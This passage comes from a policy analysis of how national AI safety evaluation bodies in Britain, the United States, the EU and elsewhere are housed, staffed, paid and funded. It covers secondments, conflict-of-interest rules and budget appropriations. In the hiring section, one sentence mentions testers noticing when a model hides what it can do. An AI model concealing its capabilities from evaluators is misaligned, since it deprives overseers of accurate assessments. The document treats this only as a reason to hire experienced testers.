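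China's AI Safety Network links several research organisations. Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that it had little government involvement and no website in Chinese. They could not tell whether the network had contributed to the projects on its English website, or whether its members would have done that work anyway. The same questions apply to France's INESIA, India's hub and any other joint institute. Good early signs to check are whether the coordinator advertises jobs in its own name and can assign a person to a test without asking another employer.

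A coordinated network still has one advantage, which is access to laboratories with decades of experience and with equipment that a new unit could not buy in a year. For a country with few AI specialists, a network may be the only practical choice, because a new institute would have to take its staff from the same laboratories. Even so, a permanent central team of perhaps ten people who could run a test by themselves would make the network far less dependent on its members' goodwill.

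### Access to classified information

Testers may need unpublished government information to judge whether a model's advice on a biological weapon would work. This favours hosting the body in a ministry or security agency rather than a university, where many researchers are foreign citizens without clearance and the work depends on open discussion.

Britain placed its institute in a civilian ministry and then built links to the secret parts of government. In a statement to Parliament on changing the institute's name from "safety" to "security", ministers said it would work with the defence ministry's laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community, and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute later hired Adam Beaumont, the chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as its interim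 director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that the appointment would strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies.

Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, when Henry de Zoete became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete is a technology founder and government adviser who helped set up the institute. The institute's link to the intelligence agencies would have ended then if it had depended on Beaumont alone. But the job advert made relations with the national security community part of the director's duties, so the link should survive, though a new director will need time to win the agencies' trust.

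The American government divided the work among agencies. NIST says that the centre leads "unclassified evaluations" and coordinates with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. This division lets the centre hire and publish more freely. The typical failure is that its staff run the unclassified half of a test and never learn the results of the classified half, so they can't tell whether their own tests predict the real danger. An early sign of this is that the centre sends its methods to the other agencies and gets no results back.

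A body can also move too close to the intelligence and security agencies. Its staff may then have access to all the information they need but publish nothing, so outside scientists can't check their methods and recruits with academic ambitions go elsewhere. The number of technical reports a body publishes each year is a simple measure of its openness, though a fall could also mean that staff have left.

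### A start-up inside government

Britain's AI Security Institute says it was designed "like a startup in the government", to combine the state's authority with the private sector's expertise and agility. In practice, this meant a small unit with strong backing from the Prime Minister's office, a technology investor as chair, senior scientists from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and permission to depart from some of the usual rules.

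The argument for such a unit starts with hiring speed. Civil service procedures exist to make government fair and predictable, but they often take months. AI researchers are used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Under normal procedures, the institute would have lost many of them before it could make an offer. Few ministries will change their procedures for everyone just to hire a few dozen specialists, but a unit with the leader's support can get an exemption. The government used similar reasoning for its AI Taskforce, citing the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce as proof of how much an "empowered unit" answering to the Prime Minister can achieve.

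The results so far support the argument. The institute had more than 100 technical staff by June 2026, and by its own account no other government had a larger technical team working on AI safety and security. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judged it highly effective, noting that it had found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and that safety organisations around the world had adopted its testing tools. But the institute also had generous funding and an early start, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from its institutional form.

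The main objection is that a government that sets up a body by making exceptions to its rules can end it the same way. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* explains that exceptions to open competition are time-limited. The commission also attaches conditions and monitors how the institute uses the exceptions, so it could presumably tighten the rules as easily as it relaxed them. The unit's place in government also depends on the leader's favour. Most people thought the Vaccine Taskforce was a success, but by the end of 2022 ministers had split its work between other organisations.

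However, ordinary status would not have protected the British institute much better. The science ministry was an ordinary department with a Cabinet minister and several years of routines, and Burnham dissolved it in the same announcement that moved the institute closer to him. A prime minister can rearrange nearly anything in Whitehall that Parliament has not fixed in law. Ordinary status does make a unit's daily work less dependent on special permission, since a unit that hires under normal rules can keep hiring when its patron leaves.

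A start-up unit can also become more ordinary as it ages, and Britain has taken a few steps in this direction. The Civil Service Commission has extended the recruitment method it tried out with the institute to other organisations, so the method is less of an exception. In 2026 the institute advertised its directorship under the normal rules of open competition. The director is expected to stay at least three years, though under the terms of the advert this binds neither side.

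## Hiring and keeping technical staff

An evaluation body needs people who can test AI models, and the companies that build those models want the same people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that technical staff at the top companies could easily earn more than a million dollars a year. No evaluation body pays close to that. Governments have raised pay as far as their rules allow, sped up hiring and borrowed staff from universities. They also offer some work that is hard to find in a company.

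### How many technical staff the bodies have

A body's capacity is hard to judge from its total staff, because few of them may be testers. According to the European Commission, the EU AI Office's staff include technology specialists, lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants. In 2026, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that over 40 of the more than 140 staff worked in the AI safety unit, and that most of those had technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people in total in the safety and regulation units, which enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

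The best recent figure for the American centre's staffing comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many staff.

| Body | Date | Staff | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | August 2025 | About 250 | Everyone, including about 90 technical staff |
| British institute | June 2026 | About 200 | Everyone, including over 100 technical staff |
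| American centre | July 2026 | Fewer than about 67 | Everyone, if the British total was 200 |
| EU AI Office | Mid-2026 | Over 140 | Everyone, including over 40 in the safety unit |
| EU AI Office, enforcement units | August 2026 | 71 | Everyone in the safety and regulation units |

The British figures come from Transformer and from the AI Security Institute's advert for a director. They seem to show that total staff fell while technical staff rose. The institute may have cut other jobs or changed how it counts people on loan. The American figure may be lower now, since ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a "tiny" centre in November that had lost people.

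Comparable staff numbers for the smaller bodies would be hard to define. Researchers at the organizations hosting the South Korean and Singaporean bodies may split their time between projects, and in Canada a count of ministry staff would leave out grant-holders. Japan's institute at first planned to do no research of its own, so its early headcount would not have been a count of testers.

### From application to first day

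Britain's AI Security Institute first had to persuade the Civil Service Commission to grant it exceptions to open competition. In 2024 the institute argued that it had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The commission then tried a new arrangement called "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for specified kinds of role, provided that each had technical and behavioural interviews. The commission raised the number once the institute had shown that it kept to the conditions. It also publishes the more senior appointments, so outsiders can see how often the institute uses the exception.

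The institute then has to assess each applicant. An advert from August 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists six stages: a written application, a screening interview, a take-home exercise, a technical interview about the exercise, a behavioural interview and a final talk with the leadership. Someone who already does the job conducts the technical interview, which matters because a personnel department could not judge the answers. But many AI researchers expect hiring to take a week, and six stages are hard to fit into that time.

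The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page, while other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Recruits do not need an existing security clearance, because the institute sponsors their applications. The cyber job in the advert required Security Check clearance, for which candidates should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years, although the careers page mentions two years or more. The highest level of clearance usually requires ten years' residence. The institute can therefore hire a researcher straight from California but probably can't put that person on its most secret work for a long time.

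Some of the institute's jobs need no vetting. Separating secret work from the rest is probably a better way to speed up hiring than trying to make vetting faster, because many recruits can then start after basic checks.

The United States uses special hiring authorities, legal exceptions that let an agency recruit faster or pay more than the normal rules allow. NIST advertised a technical job at the American centre under one of these, direct-hire authority, which covers occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Normally an agency must score and rank applicants and give preference to military veterans. Under direct hire, the hiring manager can choose anyone who meets the minimum requirements. Applicants for this job qualified by experience alone, so an engineer without a degree could get it. The appointment could last up to four years without a new competition.

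NIST has a separate, temporary power to hire what the law calls critical technical experts. A Senate bill from February 2026 would extend this power to 2035 and set security rules for temporary fellows from outside the federal government, according to the unofficial summary on Congress.wiki.

Neither power removes the citizenship requirement. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page states that staff at the centre must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The citizenship requirement excludes many of the foreign researchers at American AI companies.

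The EU AI Office mostly uses the Commission's standard procedures. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited people to express interest in about 40 posts for contract agents, who are temporary staff outside the permanent civil service. Applicants had to register in a recruitment database and fill in a separate form by 8 September 2026. The Commission may then invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test or an interview, but passing the test does not guarantee a job. The posts will open during 2027, so a successful applicant could wait four to nearly sixteen months after the deadline. The Commission may also postpone or cancel the recruitment if the budget changes.

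The EU AI Office hires so slowly that many of the best applicants will have taken other jobs before it makes them an offer. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Transformer that this was already happening in 2025. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty at least nine months later. The office must also hire EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, which further limits an already small pool of candidates.

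The Commission did hire 27 technology specialists for the office through the standard procedures, in two rounds in 2024, and the first recruits to the office's safety unit included researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute. If all 40 new posts are filled and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will grow from 71 people to about 111, though some of the new staff will be lawyers and paralegals. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that those units needed at least 200 people.

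### Pay above the normal scale

Britain pays its AI testers a civil service base salary plus a "technical allowance" that puts them outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists. In an August 2026 job advert, total pay ranged from £65,000 at the lowest level to £145,000 at the highest, where the allowance made up almost half.

In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute advertised an ordinary civil service job, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, at £44,620. A technical employee at Level 4 has a similar base salary but earns about twice as much in total. Some technical staff can earn more than their director, whose advertised salary started at £100,000.

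The highest technical salary was worth about $196,000 at 2025 exchange rates, roughly a fifth of a million-dollar package at an AI company. AI companies pay their most sought-after researchers far more than $1 million.

The allowance has also shrunk for Levels 4 to 6. An earlier advert from the AI Security Institute listed the same total pay for these levels but lower base salaries, so the allowance was larger then.

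| Level | Total pay in both adverts | Base in earlier advert | Base in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 |

As base salaries rose, the institute cut the allowance by the same amount. Staff gained only in their pensions, because the employer contributes 28.97% of the base salary and nothing on the allowance. At Level 4, the extra contribution was about £1,400 a year. Take-home pay at each level stayed the same while prices and pay at the AI companies rose.

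The institute's leaders know about the problem. Its advert for a pay and reward lead listed work on the allowance and on retention, and described these as "top priorities" for the director and the chief technology officer.

American pay is similar at the top of the ordinary scale. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated what the American centre would need to do its job properly. It used a typical technical salary of $195,200, the highest step of the normal federal scale in Washington in 2025. With benefits and overheads, each person would cost about $350,000 a year. The think tank thought that team leaders and senior researchers would need more than the normal maximum, which the centre could pay by using special categories for senior scientific posts or jobs exempt from the usual civil service rules.

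The EU AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025. EU staff pay very little tax, so their take-home pay is better than these figures suggest. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that leave managers little room to negotiate.

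An AI researcher who accepts even the best of these offers still gives up most of what a company would pay. Special pay reduces that loss, which probably matters most to people with a mortgage or children, who might otherwise rule out a public job however much they wanted it.

### Borrowing people

A government can avoid its own pay scale by taking people on secondment, where they work temporarily for the evaluation body but stay employed by a university, a company or another agency. The British institute takes secondees, and two Oxford professors, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield, have served as its research directors.

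American agencies can borrow staff from each other, or from universities and some non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* page also offered guest researcher posts. One CAISI team takes part in a National Academies research associateship that accepts applications twice a year. National governments lend officials to the European Commission as seconded national experts. Their home employers normally keep paying their salaries, and the Commission adds a living allowance.

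Secondment gives a government body quick access to people who would never leave their university for good. It also suits short-term needs, such as for a biologist who knows one kind of virus and might be needed for only six months. But secondees return to their employers and take what they have learned with them. The Institute for Progress called secondments piecemeal and thought they would not be enough even for a minimal version of the American centre. Secondment is especially unsuitable for the people who maintain the testing software, because everyone else's work depends on it.

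Secondees from an AI company have a conflict of interest if they test their employer's models. Universities and public laboratories are safer sources of secondees, although many academics have consulting contracts with AI companies or research funding from them.

### What money does not buy

The British institute recruits partly by offering things an AI company can't. Its staff work with unreleased models from several developers, whereas a company's employees normally see only its own. Institute staff can also pursue research "without product pressure" and publish it. Their findings go directly to ministers and sometimes lead a developer to fix a model before its release.

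Access to computing power is another attraction, though probably more for academics than for staff at leading AI companies. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. A leading AI company has more computing power than that, but a university researcher may have very little.

These offers come from job adverts, which describe the work in the best light, but there is some independent evidence that the offers attract people. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become the institute's chief scientist, and he must have known what he was giving up. At least two people also moved from the EU AI Office to the British institute in 2025, although only the EU office had legal enforcement powers. They may have moved for better pay or because they preferred London to Brussels, which is not a major centre of AI research.

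A government can remove these attractions without cutting anyone's salary. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the Trump administration stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre's tests also seem to have had little influence on the government's decision that summer to block two of Anthropic's models. A researcher who had taken a pay cut to publish or to influence policy would have had much less reason to stay. ABC News mentioned departures from the centre but not their causes, so it is plausible but unproven that these events led people to leave.

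### How long people stay

In a body of stable size, the number of staff equals annual hires multiplied by the average stay in years. A body that hires 50 people a year and keeps them for two years on average has 100 staff. If the average stay falls to 15 months, or 1.25 years, the same hiring supports about 63. To get back to 100, it would have to hire 80 people a year.

The loss is greater than the fall in staff numbers because new people need time to become useful. Suppose they take three months to learn the testing tools and get access to the systems. With an average stay of two years, the body has the equivalent of about 88 fully working staff (50 hires a year × 1.75 working years each). With an average stay of 15 months, it has 50. The work it can do falls by 43%, compared with a 37% fall in total staff. The remaining experts also spend more time interviewing and training replacements.

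A body that stops hiring shrinks quickly. If it has 100 staff who stay two years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time, it would have about 61 people after a year without hiring and about 37 after two. None of the American centre's six teams was hiring on 30 September 2026, and the British institute had no technical vacancies in November 2026. A few months without adverts may only mean that the posts are full, but a long pause would seriously harm a small body.

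There are few public figures on how long staff stay. The terms of employment set some upper limits. An EU contract agent starts with a one-year contract and can stay for up to six years, and the American post could last up to four. Someone who wants to stay longer has to find another kind of contract. The British exceptions to open competition are also for a fixed period, so the institute would have to plan for them to end if it relied on them for its most important staff.

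Individual careers give a rough idea of how long senior technical staff stay. By November 2026 the British institute's careers page listed Irving as its former chief scientist and Gal as a former research director. The institute opened in 2023, so neither can have held his post for much more than three years. That may be normal for AI researchers, who change jobs often, and it need not be harmful if the institute has trained successors. But founders should still plan to replace most of their technical staff within a few years.

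A body may gain more from keeping people longer than from hiring faster. If it hires 50 people a year, raising the average stay from two years to three eventually increases its staff from 100 to 150 with no increase in hiring. A cheap retention measure, such as agreeing a second contract six months before the first one ends, could be worth as much as an expensive recruitment campaign.

### The 2025 losses at NIST

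In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed probationary employees across the federal government, including some at NIST. These are mostly people in their first year or two in a job, and agencies can dismiss them with much less procedure than other staff. New organisations were especially vulnerable. The US AI Safety Institute, as the American centre was then called, had announced its first director only a year earlier, so most of its staff were probably still on probation.

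The arithmetic above shows why a young, fast-changing body is so easy to damage in this way. If it hires 50 people a year and each stays exactly two years, half its staff are always in their first year. If each stays 15 months, 80% are.

Many more people left NIST by resigning or taking voluntary exit offers. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported that the agency had lost more than 700 positions in the year after Trump took office. Its Information Technology Laboratory, which does AI work in addition to the centre's, lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, leaving 289.

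The effect on AI testing seems to have been smaller than these numbers suggest. The centre is not part of that laboratory. Two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer in July 2026 that it was still testing new models, as it had under President Biden. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, was still there. Kevin Stine, the laboratory's director, said he would assign the remaining staff first to emerging technologies and the administration's priorities, so AI was probably better protected than other subjects.

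Other work suffered more visibly. The staff who check the encryption products the government buys had shortened their queue, but their manager said they had done so "in spite of" losing people. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that NIST's computer security division would lose knowledge that was hard to replace as people left. An AI evaluation body draws on such people when it tests whether a model can break into a computer system, so it can lose their help even if its own staff keep their jobs.

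New recruits to the American centre also have less job security than before. NIST's job advert warned that they might have to serve a one-year trial, after which they would lose their jobs unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Under older rules, an employee usually kept the job if the agency did nothing. An agency with an absent director or an overworked personnel office could now lose a good tester because nobody signed the certificate in time. Someone with an offer from an AI company would have to consider that risk as well as the lower pay.

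### Hiring people from the companies

Many of the most useful testers have worked for the companies whose models they now test. Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving of the British institute had both worked at OpenAI, as had Christiano. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at Google DeepMind, told Transformer that good AI rules need people who know in detail how developers train and deploy models. Good tests surely need such people too, because a tester who has trained models is more likely to notice when a model is hiding what it can do or when a developer's explanation makes no sense.

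Critics call this movement between government and industry a revolving door. A government tester may still own shares in a former employer, and a bad test result could reduce their value. Shares worth a million dollars would equal more than five years' pay at the top of the ordinary federal scale. Testers without shares may still avoid embarrassing a company because they hope to go back to it.

Conflict-of-interest rules deal fairly well with shares. Technical staff at the American centre must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and again every year. Ethics officials can then tell them to sell an investment or stay out of certain tests. US criminal law also bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. The EU AI Office's new contract agents will also have to follow conflict-of-interest rules.

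Small bodies have more trouble with conflicts of interest than large ones, even under identical rules, because they have fewer people who can replace a barred tester. If a body has three cyber specialists, each from a different company and each barred from testing their former employer's models, every company's models still have two possible testers. A body with only one specialist must either leave the former employer's models untested or grant a waiver.

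Hopes of a future job are harder to control because nobody has to declare them. Britain's rules on business appointments let the government delay a senior official's move to a company or attach conditions to it. A long ban on such moves would discourage dishonesty but make recruiting harder. Someone who planned to spend two years in government and was then barred from the industry for another two would give up four years of company pay.

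Narrower rules seem better for a body that is already short of applicants. It could bar former staff from dealing with it on behalf of a new employer for a year or two after they leave, and require two people from different backgrounds to approve every test result. Publishing the methods and results would also help, since outside researchers could notice if tests of one company's models were unusually gentle. The American centre lost that safeguard when it stopped publishing.

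A government could also refuse to hire anyone who has worked for an AI company. The White House did something similar in April 2026, when it removed Collin Burns as director of the American centre after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a newspaper account cited by MeriTalk. A rule covering all staff would remove one source of bias, but it would also have kept out Christiano, Leung and Irving.

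## Securing a budget

An evaluation body can't responsibly offer a researcher a three-year contract without knowing whether it will have money in the third year. Public money reaches it in stages. A finance ministry or president proposes a sum, the legislature votes on it (usually as part of a much larger total for the host), and the host decides how much to pass on. The body can lose money at any stage, and press announcements usually describe only the first.

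### Britain's multi-year promises

In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for its AI taskforce as start-up money rather than a yearly budget. When the taskforce became an institute that November, the government promised in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* to repeat its 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Labour could have dropped that promise when it took office in July 2024, but Chancellor Rachel Reeves pledged £240 million for the institute in the 2025 Spending Review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A spending review sets each ministry's budget for several years.

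The £240 million pledged to the institute could come to £60 million or £80 million a year, depending on whether it covers four years or three. The Treasury's £2 billion for AI as a whole runs for four years, from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to the trade journal Highways Magazine, but the review set day-to-day budgets for only three.

The next chancellor, John Healey, added to this in his first Budget. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute "an additional £120 million". That sentence doesn't specify which years the money covers, although the same announcement promises £10 million "per year" for research on AI and jobs. If the institute spent all the new money in 2027–28, its budget that year would be about £180 million. If it spread the money over the three years to 2029–30, it would have about £100 million a year.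 Spreading the money seems more likely, because an institute of 200 people would struggle to triple its spending in one year and then cut it back.

A multi-year settlement is a plan, not a law, so a chancellor can change it at any Budget, and Parliament still votes on the government's spending every year. Parliament votes on totals for whole ministries, so the government decides the institute's share. In July 2026 the prime minister abolished the ministry that held the institute's budget, and the government had to move the money to the institute's new host. The extra £120 million came three months later, so the move doesn't seem to have hurt the institute's finances.

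A multi-year settlement offers mostly practical protection. Managers can sign a three-year contract or reserve computing time for the following year, and a minister who wants to cut the budget has to go back on a published figure. But inflation reduces the value of a settlement fixed in cash. At 3% a year, £60 million in the fourth year buys about what £55 million bought in the first.

### America's yearly appropriations

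The American centre has to wait for Congress to approve its budget every year. The US fiscal year starts on 1 October, and agencies begin preparing their budgets long before. In June 2026 NIST was spending its 2026 money, waiting for Congress to decide on 2027 and drafting its request for 2028 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). If an official had realised that month that a new kind of model needed a new kind of test, they would normally have had to wait until October 2027 for extra money. By then, at the rate the British institute estimated in early 2026, models would have been able to complete hacking tasks about ten times as long.

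For fiscal 2026, President Trump asked Congress for an 18.2% cut to the bill that funds the Commerce and Justice departments and the science agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). NIST would have lost $325 million, MeriTalk reported. Congress refused, and the House passed the final bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, with the White House's support, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The agreement gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for the centre.

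That vote came in January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year and after a record-long government shutdown. Fiscal 2027 also began without a full-year budget, so Congress passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that normally lets agencies keep spending at the previous year's rate but not start anything new. By early December 2026, the centre had spent nearly six of the previous fourteen months without a full-year budget.

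In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration proposed raising the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million, with $11 million of the increase for rapid testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The increase would pay for 34 new posts, but pay and benefits account for just under a third of it in the first year, partly because NIST assumed the posts would take time to fill. Much of the rest would go on contracts, equipment and communications. With the increase, NIST planned to publish eight reports on leading models in 2027 and twelve a year by 2029, compared with four and five without it.

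Gates and Szakal put the new total at $28 million instead of $27 million, a difference that seems to come from inflation. NIST's whole AI budget would rise from $56 million to $73 million. About $0.9 million of that rise only covers higher prices, and the formal request leaves it out of the centre's increase.

The same request that would expand the centre would cut NIST's overall budget by 28%, not counting money that Congress had directed to particular projects. It would cut biotechnology by 35% and also reduce funding for cybersecurity and basic measurement. Part of the centre's gain could therefore come at the expense of people it relies on, such as biologists elsewhere in NIST whom its testers might ask whether a model's advice on making a toxin would work.

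Congress has not yet decided on the FY27 budget. The House Appropriations Committee approved the House version in May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). According to the committee's Democrats, that bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, which is $4 million less than the president requested. With that total, the centre can get its increase only if NIST's other laboratories take roughly the cuts he proposed.

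In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* put NIST's total at $1.1 billion and gave no figure for the centre. According to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the two chambers were still negotiating and the stopgap would expire on 11 December. Until a final bill passes, the centre probably can't fill the 34 new posts.

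A separate bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation permits spending up to a certain amount but provides no money by itself. The $20 million is less than the administration requested for 2027. The House Science Committee's record shows that Obernolte proposed raising the figure to $100 million and then withdrew the amendment.

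When he withdrew the amendment, he said nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. At a hearing in July, Obernolte estimated that the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said it could use more money. The centre had received $10 million in each of the previous three years, so agreement between the parties had not yet increased its funding.

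### Ceilings, floors and unspent money

NIST's instructions require it to spend "no less than $55 million" on AI, of which "up to $10 million" can go to the centre. NIST could therefore give the centre only $3 million and still comply, but it must spend at least $45 million on AI work outside the centre. This wording protects NIST's own AI research better than it protects the centre.

People often mistake a funding ceiling for a grant. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 25 other organisations wrote to Congress asking for more money for NIST, and their letter described the $10 million as "allocated" to the centre (ARI, 2026). The centre did receive about that much, but only because NIST chose to pass it on.

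Congress added other protections for 2026. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies must give 45 days' notice of layoffs and get the appropriations committees' approval before cutting a listed programme or moving its money. The approval requirement works well for a programme with a fixed sum. Its effect is less clear for a body with only a funding ceiling, because there is no set amount below which that body's funding would count as cut.

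A funding floor has two drawbacks. The host can't move the money to something more urgent, and the floor lasts only as long as the appropriation that contains it. The Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding when a new majority in Congress wrote the next budget, and a floor in the old budget would not have protected it.

Money that Congress has voted may also go unspent. In 2025, when NIST lost many staff, it committed only $38 million of its $51 million for AI and filled the equivalent of 67 of its 81 approved AI posts. NIST could carry the rest of the money forward, and it planned to commit $70 million in 2026 although Congress had voted only $56 million. But a body that regularly fails to spend its budget is an easy target for cuts. The Stand Up for Science Foundation reports growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend money.

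The safest arrangement for an evaluation body would probably be a minimum budget set aside specifically for it and guaranteed by law for several years. Neither Britain nor the United States has quite that. The British institute has its own budget for several years, but no law requires the government to spend it. The American centre's host is legally guaranteed a minimum budget, but only for one year.

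### Comparing budgets between countries

Governments announce these budgets in different currencies, for different periods and for different purposes. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute in 2024. Australia committed A$29.9 million, and Australian budgets usually state such sums over four years. The European Commission's AI Office started with €46.5 million. The table converts these sums to US dollars per year. The pound rate comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gave £120 million as $161 million in October 2026. The other rates are rounded from late 2025 values.

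| Body | Sum announced | Conversion | US dollars per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2025 settlement | £240m, assumed to cover four years | 240 ÷ 4 × 1.34 | About $80m |
| Britain, with the 2026 addition | A further £120m, assumed to cover three years | (60 + 40) × 1.34 | About $134m |
| United States, 2026 | Up to $10m for one year | None needed | Up to $10m |
| United States, 2027 request | $27m for one year | None needed | $27m, if Congress agrees |
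| Canada | C$50m over five years | 50 ÷ 5 × 0.72 | About $7m |
| Australia | A$29.9m, assumed to cover four years | 29.9 ÷ 4 × 0.65 | About $5m |
| Singapore | $37m in 2022, assumed to cover five years | 37 ÷ 5 | About $7m, for all the host centre's work |
| European Union | €46.5m to start the office | 46.5 × 1.16 = $54m, once | Not comparable |
| Japan | Part of its host agency's budget | None possible | Not comparable |
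| South Korea | Part of its host institute's budget | None possible | Not comparable |

The Canadian, Australian, Singaporean and European figures date from the founding of each body or earlier, and governments may have changed them since. Britain is still far ahead. Its lower figure is about eight times the American ceiling, and no reasonable change to the assumptions would close that gap. Britain also leads in staff, though by a smaller margin. The American centre's $11 million would pay for about 31 people at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 each. The British institute's $80 million comes to about $400,000 for each of its 200 staff, including computing and all other costs.

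The most common mistake in such comparisons is to read a one-off sum as a yearly budget. Britain's £100 million of 2023 was a starting sum, and reading it as an annual figure makes the 2025 settlement look like a 40% cut to the institute's budget. The EU's €46.5 million is also a starting sum, and the Commission probably pays many of the office's staff from its general administrative budget, so the running cost could be higher or lower. Obernolte's bill would authorise $120 million in total over six years, whereas Britain's extra £120 million may cover only three years and comes on top of an existing budget.

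Totals for a whole programme or host cause similar confusion. City AM's headline figure for the October Budget was £700 million, which *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) described as money for AI safety and British tech firms. The institute's share was about a sixth of that.

NIST's total budget rose by 60% between 2025 and 2026, from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, mostly because legislators earmarked $663 million of the 2026 total for particular projects. Without earmarks, the budget rose by 2.3%, and the part that pays for NIST's laboratories fell by 1.6%. AIP's *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026) leaves earmarks out of its charts unless it states otherwise.

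Grants and computing are harder to separate from running costs. If half of the Canadian institute's C$10 million a year went to grants for outside scientists, the ministry would have C$5 million left for its own staff and tests. The grants may produce good research, but the ministry can't tell the scientists who receive them to test a new model next week.

The British institute has priority access to a public computing programme worth about 25 times the institute's yearly budget on the lower estimate, so adding the two would make the budget figure meaningless. The institute uses only part of the programme and can't spend any of it on salaries. A fair comparison would list the value of the computing time the institute uses separately from its budget.

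### Gifts from developers

AI companies now support some public AI work with gifts. Britain's October package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in model credits (prepaid use of their models), according to HM Treasury. The lab is separate from the AI Security Institute, but it shows how large such gifts can be, since the credits could be worth twice the public money.

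The amount a government saves this way is hard to estimate. The figure is again "up to" £200 million, so the lab may receive less. It presumably reflects the companies' ordinary prices, and providing the service probably costs them much less. A lab saves the full amount only if it would otherwise have bought the same service. Credits are also useful because they let scientists try expensive analyses they could never have justified paying for, but this doesn't save the government money.

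Accepting computing credits from an AI developer is more awkward for an evaluation body than for a biology lab, because the evaluation body tests the donor's products. The tests can use a lot of computing, since staff run each one many times to see how often the model succeeds. There is a good argument that the developer should bear this cost. Drug companies in many countries pay fees for regulators to review their medicines, and few people think the public should pay instead. But the law sets those fees, and a company has to pay them even if it dislikes the result, whereas a developer can stop giving credits at any time.

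Suppose an institute has a budget of £10 million and needs to spend £2 million of it on using AI models. A developer offers the £2 million as credits, and the institute uses the money saved to hire ten more people. Two years later, the institute finds a serious flaw in the developer's newest model. If the developer ends the credits, the institute must dismiss the ten people or stop much of its testing. The director knows this when deciding how strongly to word the report, so the credits could influence the wording even if the developer never makes a threat.

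James and colleagues found that agencies less dependent on Parliament's money were somewhat safer from closure. This is weak support for taking money from companies, because an agency that earns fees from thousands of users is much safer than one that depends on two or three donors.

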